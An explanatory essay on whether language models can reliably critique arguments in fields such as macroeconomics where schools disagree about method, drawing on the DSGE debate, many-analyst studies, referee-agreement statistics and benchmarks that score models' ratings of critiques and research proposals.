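# Can language models reliably critique reasoning in fields whose experts disagree about method?

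## Critique, method and disagreement among experts

A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a request. Researchers, editors and members of the public now ask these models for critiques, which are texts that explain what is wrong with an argument or a study and why it matters. In mathematics or software, a proof checker or a test run can often settle whether a critique is right. But in macroeconomics, trade policy and similar fields, experts have disagreed for decades about which kinds of evidence or analysis can support a conclusion. Such a lasting disagreement is called a method dispute, and the groups on each side, who share views about method and often about policy, are called schools. The schools would not agree on what is wrong with a given paper, so it is hard to judge a model's critique of it.

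A language model writes a critique by taking in the paper and the request as one sequence of short pieces of text, then repeatedly predicting a likely next piece and adding it until the critique is complete. Training shapes these predictions in two stages. The model first learns to continue text of every sort, including textbooks, journal articles, referee reports and economists' arguments on blogs. Its developers then adjust it towards replies that people, or other models, rate highly. The model can therefore raise objections from every school, but it can also raise objections that are typical of referee reports and fit the paper poorly. For example, referees in applied economics complain so often about omitted variables that a model can write the complaint without having identified a particular variable.

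Many current systems work through intermediate steps before they answer, look up related papers, and rerun a paper's code when they have it. If a system has recalculated a table, its critique of that table deserves more trust than one from a system that had only the prose, even though the two critiques may read much the same.

### Three kinds of flaw

Suppose economists study a tariff on imported steel. They split a country into two groups of regions with ten million workers each. Factories in the first group use a lot of imported steel, and factories in the second use little. After the tariff, employment in the first group falls by 1.2 percent relative to the second. The economists multiply 1.2 percent by ten million and conclude that the country lost 120,000 jobs because of the tariff.

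The paper's text gives the difference as 2.1 percent, but its table gives 1.2. This is a checkable error, a flaw that every school would accept once someone pointed it out. Wrong sums, coding mistakes and misquoted sources are also checkable errors. Whether such an error matters is a separate question, and this one hardly does, because the 120,000 was calculated from the table.

The headline figure has a worse problem, because a comparison between two halves of a country shows only how differently they fared. Suppose that 60,000 workers lost their jobs in the exposed half and 60,000 people found new ones in the other. Employment then falls by 0.6 percent on one side and rises by 0.6 percent on the other, so the difference is 1.2 percent, but the country has lost no jobs. Or suppose that foreign governments retaliated, and employment dropped by 1 percent everywhere and by a further 1.2 percent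 in the exposed half. The difference is again 1.2 percent, but now the country has lost 320,000 jobs. A reasoning gap is a conclusion that does not follow from a study's own evidence and assumptions. A critic can demonstrate one without new data, by describing a possible case in which the evidence is right and the conclusion is wrong. Economic theory helps people think of such cases, and *Economics: Between Prediction and Criticism* makes the general point that a theory can be useful for exposing weak arguments as well as for predicting.

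Now a referee says the paper should have used a structural economic model of trade. Such a model uses equations to describe how firms, households and foreign suppliers respond to prices, and the economist uses it to calculate employment with and without the tariff. A referee who thinks only this kind of model can credibly answer national questions will consider its absence a serious fault. Another economist may reply that the numbers these equations require are themselves guesswork, and that a solid regional estimate is better than a shaky national one. The referee has made a method objection, a criticism that has force only for someone who accepts a particular school's standards.

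The objection and the gap are closely related in this example, and a careless critique will confuse them. Both schools accept that the 1.2 percent does not yield a national total on its own, but they disagree about how to fix the problem. One would have the authors withdraw the national claim and keep the regional one, while the other would have them build the structural economic model.

### Facts, values and method

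Economists debating the steel tariff may disagree about a fact, such as how many jobs it eliminated. They may agree on the number but disagree about values, such as whether steelworkers' jobs are worth higher prices for car buyers. Or they may disagree about method, such as whether the national number can be estimated by comparing regions. In practice, the disagreement about method prolongs the one about facts, because each school discounts the other's evidence.

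Evidence cannot settle some questions. In *The Trouble with Macroeconomics*, Romer (2016) gives the example of the movement to abolish slavery, whose members had to decide whether imprisoning criminals also counted as slavery. Neither logic nor fact could resolve this, so some authority had to choose. Evidence does bear on questions of method, but it seldom settles them. One reason, which Noahpinion's *This year's econ critics make a few good points* explains, is that every study of cause and effect rests on assumptions that nobody can prove. If employment holds up after a state raises its minimum wage, a researcher measuring the effect of the increase has to assume that the government did not act because it expected a boom. The researcher can only persuade others in the field that this assumption is plausible. If the field contains two schools with different ideas of what is plausible, one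 will accept a paper that the other rejects.

### A method dispute in macroeconomics

One long-running dispute of this kind concerns dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which represent a whole economy, with its households, firms and central bank, as a system of equations exposed to random shocks. Romer, an economist at New York University, wrote that much of the work in macroeconomics "no longer qualifies as scientific research".

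The charge rests on what economists call the identification problem. In Romer's simplest illustration, an economist has labour-market data that pair wages with hours worked, and wants to know how strongly employers cut hours when the wage rises. Each data point is where a demand curve crossed a supply curve. Both curves shift, so the data alone do not reveal the slope of either. Romer generated such data from known curves and asked a statistics package to estimate them, and the package returned an error. It produced an estimate when Romer assumed that the supply curve is vertical, and a different one when he assumed instead that the curve passes through the origin. At least one of the two assumptions had to be false, and nothing in the data could show which. Romer calls such assumptions "facts with unknown truth value".

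The problem grows with the size of the economic model. If each of *m* variables may depend on all the others, a linear system has *m*(*m* − 1) slopes and *m* constants, or *m*² unknowns in total. The averages in the data provide only *m* equations. The data also show how the variables move together, but in Romer's account the economist needs all of that information to work out how the random errors move together. A much-cited DSGE model by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters has seven variables, so it has 49 unknowns and 7 equations, and 42 numbers have to come from somewhere else. If people's expectations also affect their decisions, that number rises to 91. Economists supply some of these numbers as priors, which are starting beliefs about a quantity that the estimation then updates. Romer complains that a tight prior on an obscure quantity can determine the estimate of an important one, and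 that few readers will notice.

Romer would rather look for natural experiments, episodes in which one thing changed and the rest stayed more or less the same, even if that means discarding nearly all the data. The favourite case is the early 1980s. Soon after Paul Volcker took over the US Federal Reserve in August 1979, the central bank's interest rate, net of inflation, rose from roughly zero to about 5 percent. Two recessions followed, and inflation fell. In the second recession, unemployment rose from 7.2 to 10.8 percent.

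Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt (2018), in *On DSGE Models*, consider a central bank that wants to replace its inflation target with a price-level target. The outcome will be the net effect of forces that pull in different directions in different parts of the economy. Nobody can run a randomised trial on whole economies. History may offer a similar switch, but no two episodes are the same, so its relevance is always open to doubt. It is unclear which statistical relationships from past data would survive the new policy. Small economic models of one market at a time leave somebody to combine the results by informal judgement. They therefore see "no credible alternative" to an economic model of the whole economy. Christiano and colleagues had put this more starkly in a draft the previous year, which said that DSGE models are the only place where economists can do experiments.

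The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Christiano and colleagues concede that data on the whole economy cannot distinguish between many DSGE models that give different answers about policy, which comes close to Romer's premise. They would choose between the models using data on individual households and firms, while Romer would use clean historical episodes. They also disagree about how easy DSGE models are to criticise. Christiano and colleagues praise the models' openness, since anyone can point to a suspicious assumption, whereas Romer thinks hardly anyone will find the assumptions in the mathematics.

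Some objections in the dispute aren't about method. Romer writes that neither "identify" nor "identification" occurs in Smets and Wouters's 2007 paper, which a word search can check. Christiano and colleagues accuse another critic, Joseph Stiglitz, of plain mistakes, including the claim that DSGE models before the 2008 crisis left out financial frictions (obstacles to borrowing and lending). They cite two models from the 1990s that included them. Romer's paper may also contain a gap in reasoning. He quotes Smets and Wouters's finding that monetary policy shocks explain little of the variation in output, and treats it as if it meant that monetary policy hardly matters in their economic model. But in this literature, a shock is only the part of policy that departs from the central bank's usual rule, so policy could have large effects even if the shocks are small and explain little of the variation.

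A careful critic of either paper would separate these points from the central question of what outside information an economist may rely on when the data are insufficient. A language model can write Romer's objection to almost any DSGE paper, and the objection from Christiano and colleagues to almost any historical case study. Both objections will read well, so the quality of the prose doesn't help in choosing between them.

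### How far experts differ on the same material

Romer and the defenders of DSGE models have positions to protect, but researchers with much less at stake differ too. Many-analyst studies measure how much they differ by giving many teams the same data and question to work on independently.

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, using survey data from 31 countries. Of these teams, 71 obtained numerical results, from 1,253 statistical specifications in all. A little over half of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 16.9 percent were significantly positive. The teams also gave 89 written verdicts, more than one per team because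 some judged two measures of immigration separately. They rejected the hypothesis 54 times, supported it 23 times, and called it untestable with these data 12 times. Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 decisions and characteristics of the teams, including expertise and prior opinions, but these left about 95 percent of the variation in the estimates unexplained. Other studies, however, do link researchers' politics to their findings.

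The article itself contains a checkable error. It gives 23 out of 89 as 28.5 percent, when the correct figure is 25.8, so the three shares it lists add up to 102.7 percent. Well over a hundred co-authors and a leading journal missed the error, though it doesn't affect the argument.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, raised a more serious objection, that the teams had tested several hypotheses rather than one. They could choose among different measures of immigration and six measures of policy support, ranging from health care to housing, so nobody should expect their answers to agree. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had reproduced a common situation in social science, where researchers have a given hypothesis and some data that look suitable for testing it. Both points seem right. If so, part of the spread in results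 comes from disagreement about what the question means, and a critic who has only one finished paper may never learn that the question had other readings.

A later experiment separates the sources of disagreement better. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues (2025) had 146 teams estimate how DACA, a US programme that lets some immigrants who arrived as children stay and work, affected the probability that eligible people work full-time. Each team made the estimate three times. In the first round, teams made nearly all the choices themselves. In the second, the organisers specified the affected and comparison groups. In the third, they also supplied cleaned data. The middle half of the estimates, weighted by precision, spanned 3.1 percentage points in the first round, 4.0 in the second and 2.4 in the third. Most teams' estimates were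 therefore fairly close, but the extremes were far apart, with first-round estimates ranging from a fall of 4.9 points to a rise of 66. The share of teams that found a statistically significant effect was 78 percent in the first round, 60 in the second and 64 in the third.

The spread widened in the second round largely because some teams did not fully follow the prescribed design. It narrowed once the organisers took over the data cleaning, although the drop in variance was not statistically significant. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from steps that published papers barely describe, such as deciding which people stay in the sample, and only part of it from the methodological principles of different schools. Peer review made no measurable difference. After each round, the organisers randomly selected two thirds of the researchers and paired them to review each other's work.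 But revision was optional and most researchers chose not to revise, so this is weak evidence about peer review at journals, which usually require authors to respond to referees by revising.

Huntington-Klein, Arenas, Beam and colleagues (2021) had already found much the same on a smaller scale in *The influence of hidden researcher decisions in applied microeconomics*. Seven researchers redid each of two published analyses. No two reported the same sample size, and for one analysis they disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative. The standard deviation of their estimates was three to four times the average standard error they reported, so a reader who relied on the reported errors would have greatly underestimated the uncertainty.

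Published findings hold up better than this might suggest. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), an article in *Nature*, reports how teams of researchers organized by the Institute for Replication reworked 79 papers in economics and 31 in political science. Using the original data and code, the teams could reproduce the published results about 85 percent of the time. They then varied the analysis in ways they considered reasonable, such as changing the control variables or dropping outliers. Of the estimates that were statistically significant in the original papers, 72 percent stayed significant and kept their sign. Estimates survived least often when teams changed how a paper measured its outcome, at 45 percent, though that figure rests on only 96 estimates. These rates don't show how many of the findings are true, and teams with more coding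 experience tended to find lower survival rates.

The same teams found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers. Some were serious, such as large-scale duplication of observations or a mislabelled treatment variable, and a referee with only the article could not have seen them. The teams spent an average of 13 working days on each paper and may still have missed some errors. After they sent their reports to the original authors and discussed the findings, the two sides still disagreed about 23 percent of the articles. That is perhaps the best available measure of how much remains in dispute once everyone has looked at the same code. The papers came from journals that require data sharing, so the record elsewhere is probably worse.

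Experts agree much less when they grade a paper as a whole. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 48 studies of journal refereeing, which together covered 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation was .34. Roughly a third of the variation in ratings, in other words, reflected judgements that the referees shared, and the remaining two thirds reflected their disagreement. For studies that used Cohen's kappa the average was .17. Kappa compares the observed rate of agreement, $p_o$, with the rate that chance alone would produce, $p_e$:

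$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Two referees who each accept half of all papers by tossing a coin will agree 50 percent of the time. Referees with the same acceptance rate and a kappa of .17 will agree 58.5 percent of the time.

A known weakness of kappa is that it can be low even though referees seldom differ, because chance agreement is already high when nearly all papers get the same verdict. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* uses an alternative statistic to argue that the pessimistic view of refereeing should be reconsidered, but its evidence comes from one German journal, where referees agreed about acceptance but not about rejection. There is also no obvious way to pick referees who will agree. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, looked for causes of disagreement in 134,991 reviews of grant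 applications to four Norwegian funders. They examined factors including the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, and most of the effects they found were small.

These figures measure agreement on verdicts, which is a poor guide to agreement about flaws. Two referees of the tariff study could each find a real flaw and still reach different verdicts. One might notice the wrong percentage and recommend minor corrections, while the other notices the leap to a national total and recommends rejection.

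### What "reliable" could mean

For checkable errors, "reliable" can keep its ordinary sense. A reliable model finds most of the errors, raises few false alarms, and does about as well when run again. Anyone with a set of papers whose errors are already known can test this, but the test should count only errors the model could find in the material it was given. A model that has only the article cannot find a mislabelled variable in the code, so missing that error is not evidence about its ability to reason.

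Human judges from more than one school should decide whether a critique has found a gap in reasoning. It has found one if it names the missing step and economists who disagree about structural economic models all accept that the conclusion fails without that step. Ideally, the critique also gives an example, such as the 60,000 jobs that disappear from one half of the country and reappear in the other. The economists need not have noticed the gap before reading the critique, since experts overlook different things. The overlap between a model's list of criticisms and a single referee's list is a much worse measure.

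Experts in these fields do not agree on which objections to method are valid. A language model that always sided with the majority in polls of leading economists would show only that it can predict the polls. Readers can still reasonably expect a critique to name the school whose standard it applies, in terms that members of that school would recognise, and to explain how the conclusion would change for someone who accepts the objection. The model should also apply the standard evenly. If it criticises a regional comparison for lacking a structural economic model when the comparison finds that a tariff destroyed jobs, but not when it finds that the tariff created them, it is unreliable whichever school is right about structural economic models.

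## Grading a critique when there is no agreed answer

To measure how well a model criticises economists, a researcher has to compare its critiques with a reference standard. If the mistake is in arithmetic, the standard is the correct sum. For anything more debatable, researchers mostly choose among five standards, and a high score means something different under each.

| Reference standard | What a high score can show | What it leaves open |
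|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of an expert panel | The model can tell where most of the panel stands | Whether the majority is right, and whether the model has reasons |
| Expert rating by rubric (written scoring rules) | The raters find the critiques correct and damaging | Whether experts from another school would agree |
| Planted or already known errors | The model finds flaws of that type | How well it handles reasoning gaps and method objections |
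| The author's opinion | The critique engages with the study and helps its author | Whether a critique the author disliked was right |
| Publication outcome, such as acceptance or citations | The model can predict what a field rewards | Whether the field rewards good work |

Known errors are the closest thing to an answer key, but they may not include every error in a paper. Suppose a researcher plants one error, and a model reports it along with three others. The other three may be false alarms or real errors that nobody had noticed, so somebody has to check them.

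Publication outcomes are easy to collect in large numbers. *TastyBench*, an early-stage project from 2025, had models compare summaries of papers and predict which would gather citations faster. The models did badly, though the researchers suspect that citations are a flawed proxy for good research. In a larger study, *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models used the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025 to write more than 90,000 research proposals, which the researchers compared with the papers published in those areas in 2026. The models took up the fields' tasks and methods but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, the ones that no human paper resembled did worst. This suggests that the comparison was not simply penalising good ideas that the fields had missed. Expert review would be a weaker check in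 a field with rival schools, because reviewers from the school that dominates the journals would probably favour what the journals publish.

### The ceiling on agreement

Suppose 60 percent of economists think a critique of a tariff study is sound and 40 percent think it isn't. Two economists picked at random will both call it sound with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both call it unsound with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they will agree 52 percent of the time. A model that always sides with the majority will agree with a randomly chosen economist 60 percent of the time. More generally, if a share *p* of experts is in the majority, two randomly chosen experts agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and no critic can match a randomly chosen expert with probability greater than *p*.

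A score of 60 percent on questions like this one is therefore the best possible result, though it looks poor. It is also higher than the 52 percent that economists score against one another, but a model could get it by knowing only which view most economists hold. Both scores are hard to interpret without an estimate of how often experts agree.

A panel's majority vote is more likely than a single expert's judgment to match the majority view of the profession. If 60 percent of economists consider an argument sound, the majority of a three-person panel will agree with them about 65 percent of the time, and the majority of a 25-person panel about 85 percent of the time. But a larger panel only identifies the majority view more reliably, and the label "sound" doesn't show that 40 percent of economists disagree.

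The same reasoning applies to ratings on a scale. Bornmann and colleagues found an average intraclass correlation of .34 between journal referees. If each referee's rating is a shared judgement plus independent personal noise, a model that predicted the shared judgement perfectly would correlate with one referee's ratings at only √.34, or about .58. Its correlation with the average of three referees' ratings would be about .78, because their noise partly cancels out.

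In a method dispute, however, the differences between experts' scores aren't independent noise. If economists who build structural economic models give an objection a score of 1, and economists who compare regions give it 0, the average of 0.5 matches neither group's view, yet a model graded against that average would get full marks for predicting 0.5.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

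In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) looked for a standard that could be used even when people disagree about the answer. They call a question conceptual if nobody has realistic access to the true answer and no method for resolving it is widely accepted, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Whether humans have free will is one of their examples. Mathematical questions and many empirical ones fall outside the definition, though many important subjects combine conceptual and non-conceptual questions. The effect of a tariff on employment seems to be mixed in this way. A true number exists, but nobody can observe what employment would have been without the tariff, and economists from different schools disagree about how to estimate it.

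Their central thesis is that people can grade arguments on such questions more easily and with less dispute than they can grade conclusions. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. Bob could object that many people's intuitions about particular cases depend on more than consequences, as in the trolley problem, where saving five people means killing one. He could instead object that the theory breaks down when the quantities of well-being are infinite. Comparing these objections is easier than deciding whether utilitarianism is true. People can say that the objection from intuitions is more central, that the objection from infinity is harder to dispute, and that infinity hardly matters if Alice was only discussing finite cases.

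Cooper and colleagues admit that they have little theoretical justification for the thesis. They point out that few big philosophical debates have ended, but that the two sides often recognise the same arguments as important, which is why textbooks mostly teach arguments. This supports a weaker claim than they need, because two philosophers can agree that an argument belongs in the textbook and still disagree about whether it succeeds.

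The dataset pairs 442 positions (texts that argue for something) with 951 critiques. The positions come from books, blogs, magazines, philosophy coursework and other sources, and they cover AI safety, decision theory (the study of rational choice), ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and a few other subjects. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. Cooper and colleagues chose many of these as hard cases, because the best AI judges (language models used to grade texts) disagreed about them. Raters did not see the source of a critique, though they could often guess when a model had written it. Rating a short critique took them about 5 to 15 minutes.

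They gave each critique seven scores between 0 and 1:

- *Centrality* is how much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false.
- *Strength* is how far the critique refutes those claims.
- *Correctness* is the share of the critique that is true.
- *Clarity* is how well a careful reader can pin down what it means.
- *Dead weight* is the share of the text that adds nothing to the argument.
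- *Single issue* records whether the critique keeps to one point, and is not a measure of quality.
- *Overall* starts from centrality multiplied by strength, which the rater then adjusts for insight, precision and errors.

Under the rubric, an appeal to authority adds nothing to a critique's strength. "Most philosophers think dualism is false" scores zero unless reasons follow. Very generic complaints also score zero or close to it, so a referee who mentions omitted variables without naming one would earn little or nothing. A critique also earns little for a point that anyone who held the position would already know and could accept.

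In the steel tariff example, a critique that pointed out only the wrong percentage in the text would score 1 for correctness but close to 0 for centrality. The objection that a difference between two groups of regions cannot yield a national total would score close to 1 for both centrality and strength. The demand for a structural economic model is harder to rate. An economist who builds such models might give it a strength of 0.8, and one who considers them guesswork might give it 0.1. The rubric shows where the two disagree, but it provides no way to decide who is right.

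### A critique that fooled a model

One position in the dataset is that an "ought" can be derived from an "is", which many philosophers consider impossible. The argument has two premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One plausible-sounding critique says that the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief already contains an "ought". But the premise only reports what she believes, so a person who thinks Bertie has no moral duties at all could accept it. Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique locates the hidden "ought" in the claim that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, because this implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. It received 0.95, 1 and 1.

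Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic, gave the mistaken critique 0.9. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the premise is grammatically descriptive, but then called the supposed trick "a well-known fallacy" and did not discuss it further. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thinking. They found that measures such as showing a model examples first can prevent some of these failures. The mistaken critique closely resembles an objection that is often correct, and Opus 4 does not seem to have checked whether that objection applied here. An equivalent mistake in economics would be to accept "correlation is not causation" as a refutation of a randomised trial.

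### Turning ratings into a score

The published results measure how well models judge critiques that already exist. A model could judge critiques well and still write poor ones, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well a model would critique a new paper.

The main measure is the weighted pairwise ranking error. Take two critiques of the same position, to which a human gave overall scores $r_i > r_j$ and a model gave $\hat{r}_i$ and $\hat{r}_j$. The loss for the pair is

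$$\ell_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat{r}_i > \hat{r}_j \\ (r_i - r_j)/2 & \text{if } \hat{r}_i = \hat{r}_j \\ r_i - r_j & \text{if } \hat{r}_i < \hat{r}_j \end{cases}$$

The error for each position is the average loss over its pairs, and the overall error is the average over positions. Suppose a human scores three critiques 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and a model scores them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1. The model has reversed the top two, for a loss of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. It has the other two pairs in the right order, so its error for this position is 0.5/3 = 0.167. If it had reversed the bottom two instead, the error would have been 0.3/3 = 0.1. Weighting by the gap between the human's scores makes sense because a small gap, such as 0.45 against 0.43, may be just noise.

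Cooper and colleagues computed this error for 856 pairs of critiques. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, had the lowest error, 0.080, which is a bit less than half the 0.173 that random scores gave. Several other models were close enough behind that their order could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also used a custom loss that compares the scores themselves. With each Δ standing for the difference between the human's score and the model's, it is

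$$0.5\,|\Delta_{\text{overall}}| + 0.2\,|\Delta_{\text{centrality} \times \text{strength}}| + 0.1\,|\Delta_{\text{clarity}}| + 0.1\,|\Delta_{\text{correctness}}| + 0.05\,|\Delta_{\text{dead weight}}| + 0.05\,|\Delta_{\text{single issue}}|$$

If the human found the critique very unclear, only the overall and clarity scores count, each with a weight of 0.5. The loss uses the product of centrality and strength because raters often can't tell whether a critique makes a weak attack on something important or a strong attack on something unimportant. For the mistaken critique about Aunt Dahlia, Opus 4's scores differed from Emery Cooper's by 0.9 on overall, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73.

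| Judge | Weighted pairwise ranking error | Custom loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.242 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 0.375 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 0.365 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.174 | 0.358 |
| Random scores | 0.173 | not reported |

The two measures can rank models differently. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite ranked critiques no better than chance, yet it had a lower custom loss than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked them fairly well. This is probably because the custom loss depends on how high a model's scores are in general. The average overall score in the dataset is only a little over 0.3, so a model that gives most critiques high scores will have a high loss even if it puts them in the right order. Cooper and colleagues report that, by mean squared error, only a few leading models predicted the overall score better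 than giving every critique the average score would.

The custom loss allows us to compare GPT-5 with human raters. On 209 critiques that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld had rated, Oesterheld's loss against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139, and GPT-5's was 0.208. Two other raters had losses of 0.151 and 0.159 on the critiques they shared with Cooper, and GPT-5's losses on those critiques were between 0.20 and 0.22. GPT-5 was clearly worse than a second human at predicting Cooper's ratings, though not by a huge margin.

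Extra "thinking", the long reasoning that some models produce before answering, helped little. Among ten pairs of models with and without it, the error fell in six, rose in three and stayed the same in one, and most changes were small. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this ability mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. However, their basic prompt told every model to think step by step, so even the models without extra thinking wrote out some reasoning.

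### How far discussion brought the raters together

To see how subjective the ratings were, four people independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated part of the set. They then discussed their differences in seven to eight hours of meetings, and further in writing. Raters were supposed to change a score only if an argument persuaded them, not merely because others disagreed.

The raters' average distance from the group's final scores, measured by the custom loss, ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. For nearly all the critiques that had caused large disagreements, no two raters ended up more than 0.3 apart. Most of these disagreements had come from different readings of a text or different ideas of how much detail a refutation needs. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was true still largely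 agreed about how strong the critique was. The thesis predicts this result, but it is a single case.

Some of the improvement needed no discussion. Cooper's first ratings were 0.123 away from the final average, and rechecking them reduced the gap to 0.077. Cooper could consult model ratings while rechecking, but they seemed to add little. Much of the apparent disagreement between experts therefore comes from haste, and comparing against first ratings makes the attainable score look worse than it is. GPT-5 was 0.169 away from the group's final average, much further than any of the humans.

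### Would economists agree as much?

Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the models' ranking errors are measured against Cooper's ratings alone. The other raters were mostly Cooper's co-authors and were not chosen to represent opposing schools. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results.

Three large disagreements between raters remained after discussion, two of them about critiques of political arguments. The first argument was that poverty doesn't make people less free, only less able to use their freedom. The critique compared a person born without legs to one whose legs the government removed at birth, and argued that both are equally unfree to walk. Four raters gave it overall scores from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling they found the comparison. The second argument was that the state should make every residential district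 match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. The critique objected that people have a right to choose where they live, and its scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters disagreed about whether the argument already accounted for this objection. Three cases are weak evidence, but the two political ones seem most like a dispute over economic policy.

The rule about points that are "priced in" would cause constant disputes in economics. An economist who compares regions may say that everyone in the field knows such studies miss national effects, so a critique adds nothing by mentioning this. An economist from another school may reply that if everyone knew it, the paper would not have claimed 120,000 lost jobs.

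Raters may also judge hard-to-verify empirical claims in a critique by their own uninformed sense of how likely they are. This does limited harm in philosophy, where most of the argument can be assessed from the text alone. The harm can be greater in macroeconomics, where a critique may depend on how strongly employers respond to wages, which is often what the schools dispute.

A direct test would be to recruit raters from both schools and compare how much they disagree about each critique within each school and across schools. If the two amounts are about equal, the critique's force doesn't depend on a school's standards, and the critique probably identifies a checkable error or a reasoning gap. If the raters agree within each school but not across them, the critique is a method objection. The results would show which critiques the thesis holds for and which it doesn't, a difference that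 is lost in the averages.

### Results for newer models

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) reports that the dataset has grown since 2025 to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Cooper was still the main rater and had rated all but 16 of the critiques.

The main measure has also changed. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it is now the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A model that overrates every critique by the same amount loses nothing on this measure. Based on how closely the raters agree, the dataset's creators estimate that a perfect judge would score about 85, because the human ratings contain noise.

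A model could achieve a high correlation across the whole dataset by recognising the style of a critique. In the 2025 version, critiques written by models were disproportionately weak, while long critiques by the researchers themselves were almost always strong. Comparisons within one position partly avoid this problem.

This test makes up 60 percent of the new index, which also includes two others. One consists of multiple-choice questions on decision theory, which the best models have almost mastered. The other needs no expert ratings because it only checks whether a model's answers are consistent. For example, a model should never rate "A and B" as more probable than "A" alone. Inconsistent answers can't all be right, whichever school is correct, so the test can detect some errors but can't confirm that a model is right. A similar test could check whether a model applies its standards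 evenly when it criticises economists.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest combined score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would begin to reach the limit of the critique-rating test around August 2027. Models would then predict these particular raters about as well as the noise in the ratings allows, but that would not show how well they could predict the ratings of economists from two opposing schools.

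### Choosing between research proposals

Models do much worse on a harder test of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals used to build the test. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four reading each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for reading and scoring, and another four for discussion.

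Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers outside their pair 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. Afterwards, it matched 49 percent of the time. Agreement rose clearly above chance, to 68 percent, only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues credit the combination of discussion and confidence, since discussion alone seems not to have improved agreement with outsiders. This makes the convergence among Cooper's raters less impressive, because their final scores were compared with their own group's average, and nobody checked whether a different group would have converged on the same scores.

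For the finished test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had judged with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs and explains how human agreement could reach 77 percent. The filter improves the answer key but removes most of the cases that divide experts. A similar filter in economics would discard much of the dispute about method.

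With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40 and 60 percent 95 times in 100, and the true range is wider because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. Fable 5 was therefore barely distinguishable from chance, and the other models, which scored as low as 41 percent, were not distinguishable from it. The models were released over nearly a year, but with so few pairs the test gives no clear sign of the steady progress that models have made in rating critiques.

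Each proposal answered a prompt, such as a question about how to anticipate attacks that nobody had designed tests for. Some of the models' errors came from focusing on how well a proposal answered its prompt, although they were given the same instructions as the researchers not to do so. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same prompt. Swapping the order of two proposals also shifted a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Unlike in the earlier experiments on critiques, more reasoning helped one model, Fable 5, which scored 48 percent at its lowest effort setting and 60 percent at its highest.

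Models probably do better at rating Cooper's critiques than at choosing between proposals because many of the critiques are plainly bad, and a careful reader can often see why from the text alone. Choosing between two competent proposals requires predicting which would work and deciding what matters more. Checking an economics paper for reasoning gaps is closer to rating critiques, but if the model has to decide which of several objections to the method is the serious one, its task looks more like choosing between proposals.

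From transcripts of the discussions, Baig and colleagues attributed 37 percent of the researchers' disagreements to misreadings, confusing or ambiguous material, and ignorance of earlier work, all of which discussion can resolve. They attributed another 23 percent to different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21 percent to different weights on importance, novelty and feasibility. Economists who have argued about method for decades have presumably cleared up most of their misreadings, so more discussion would probably narrow their disagreements less than it did for Cooper's raters.

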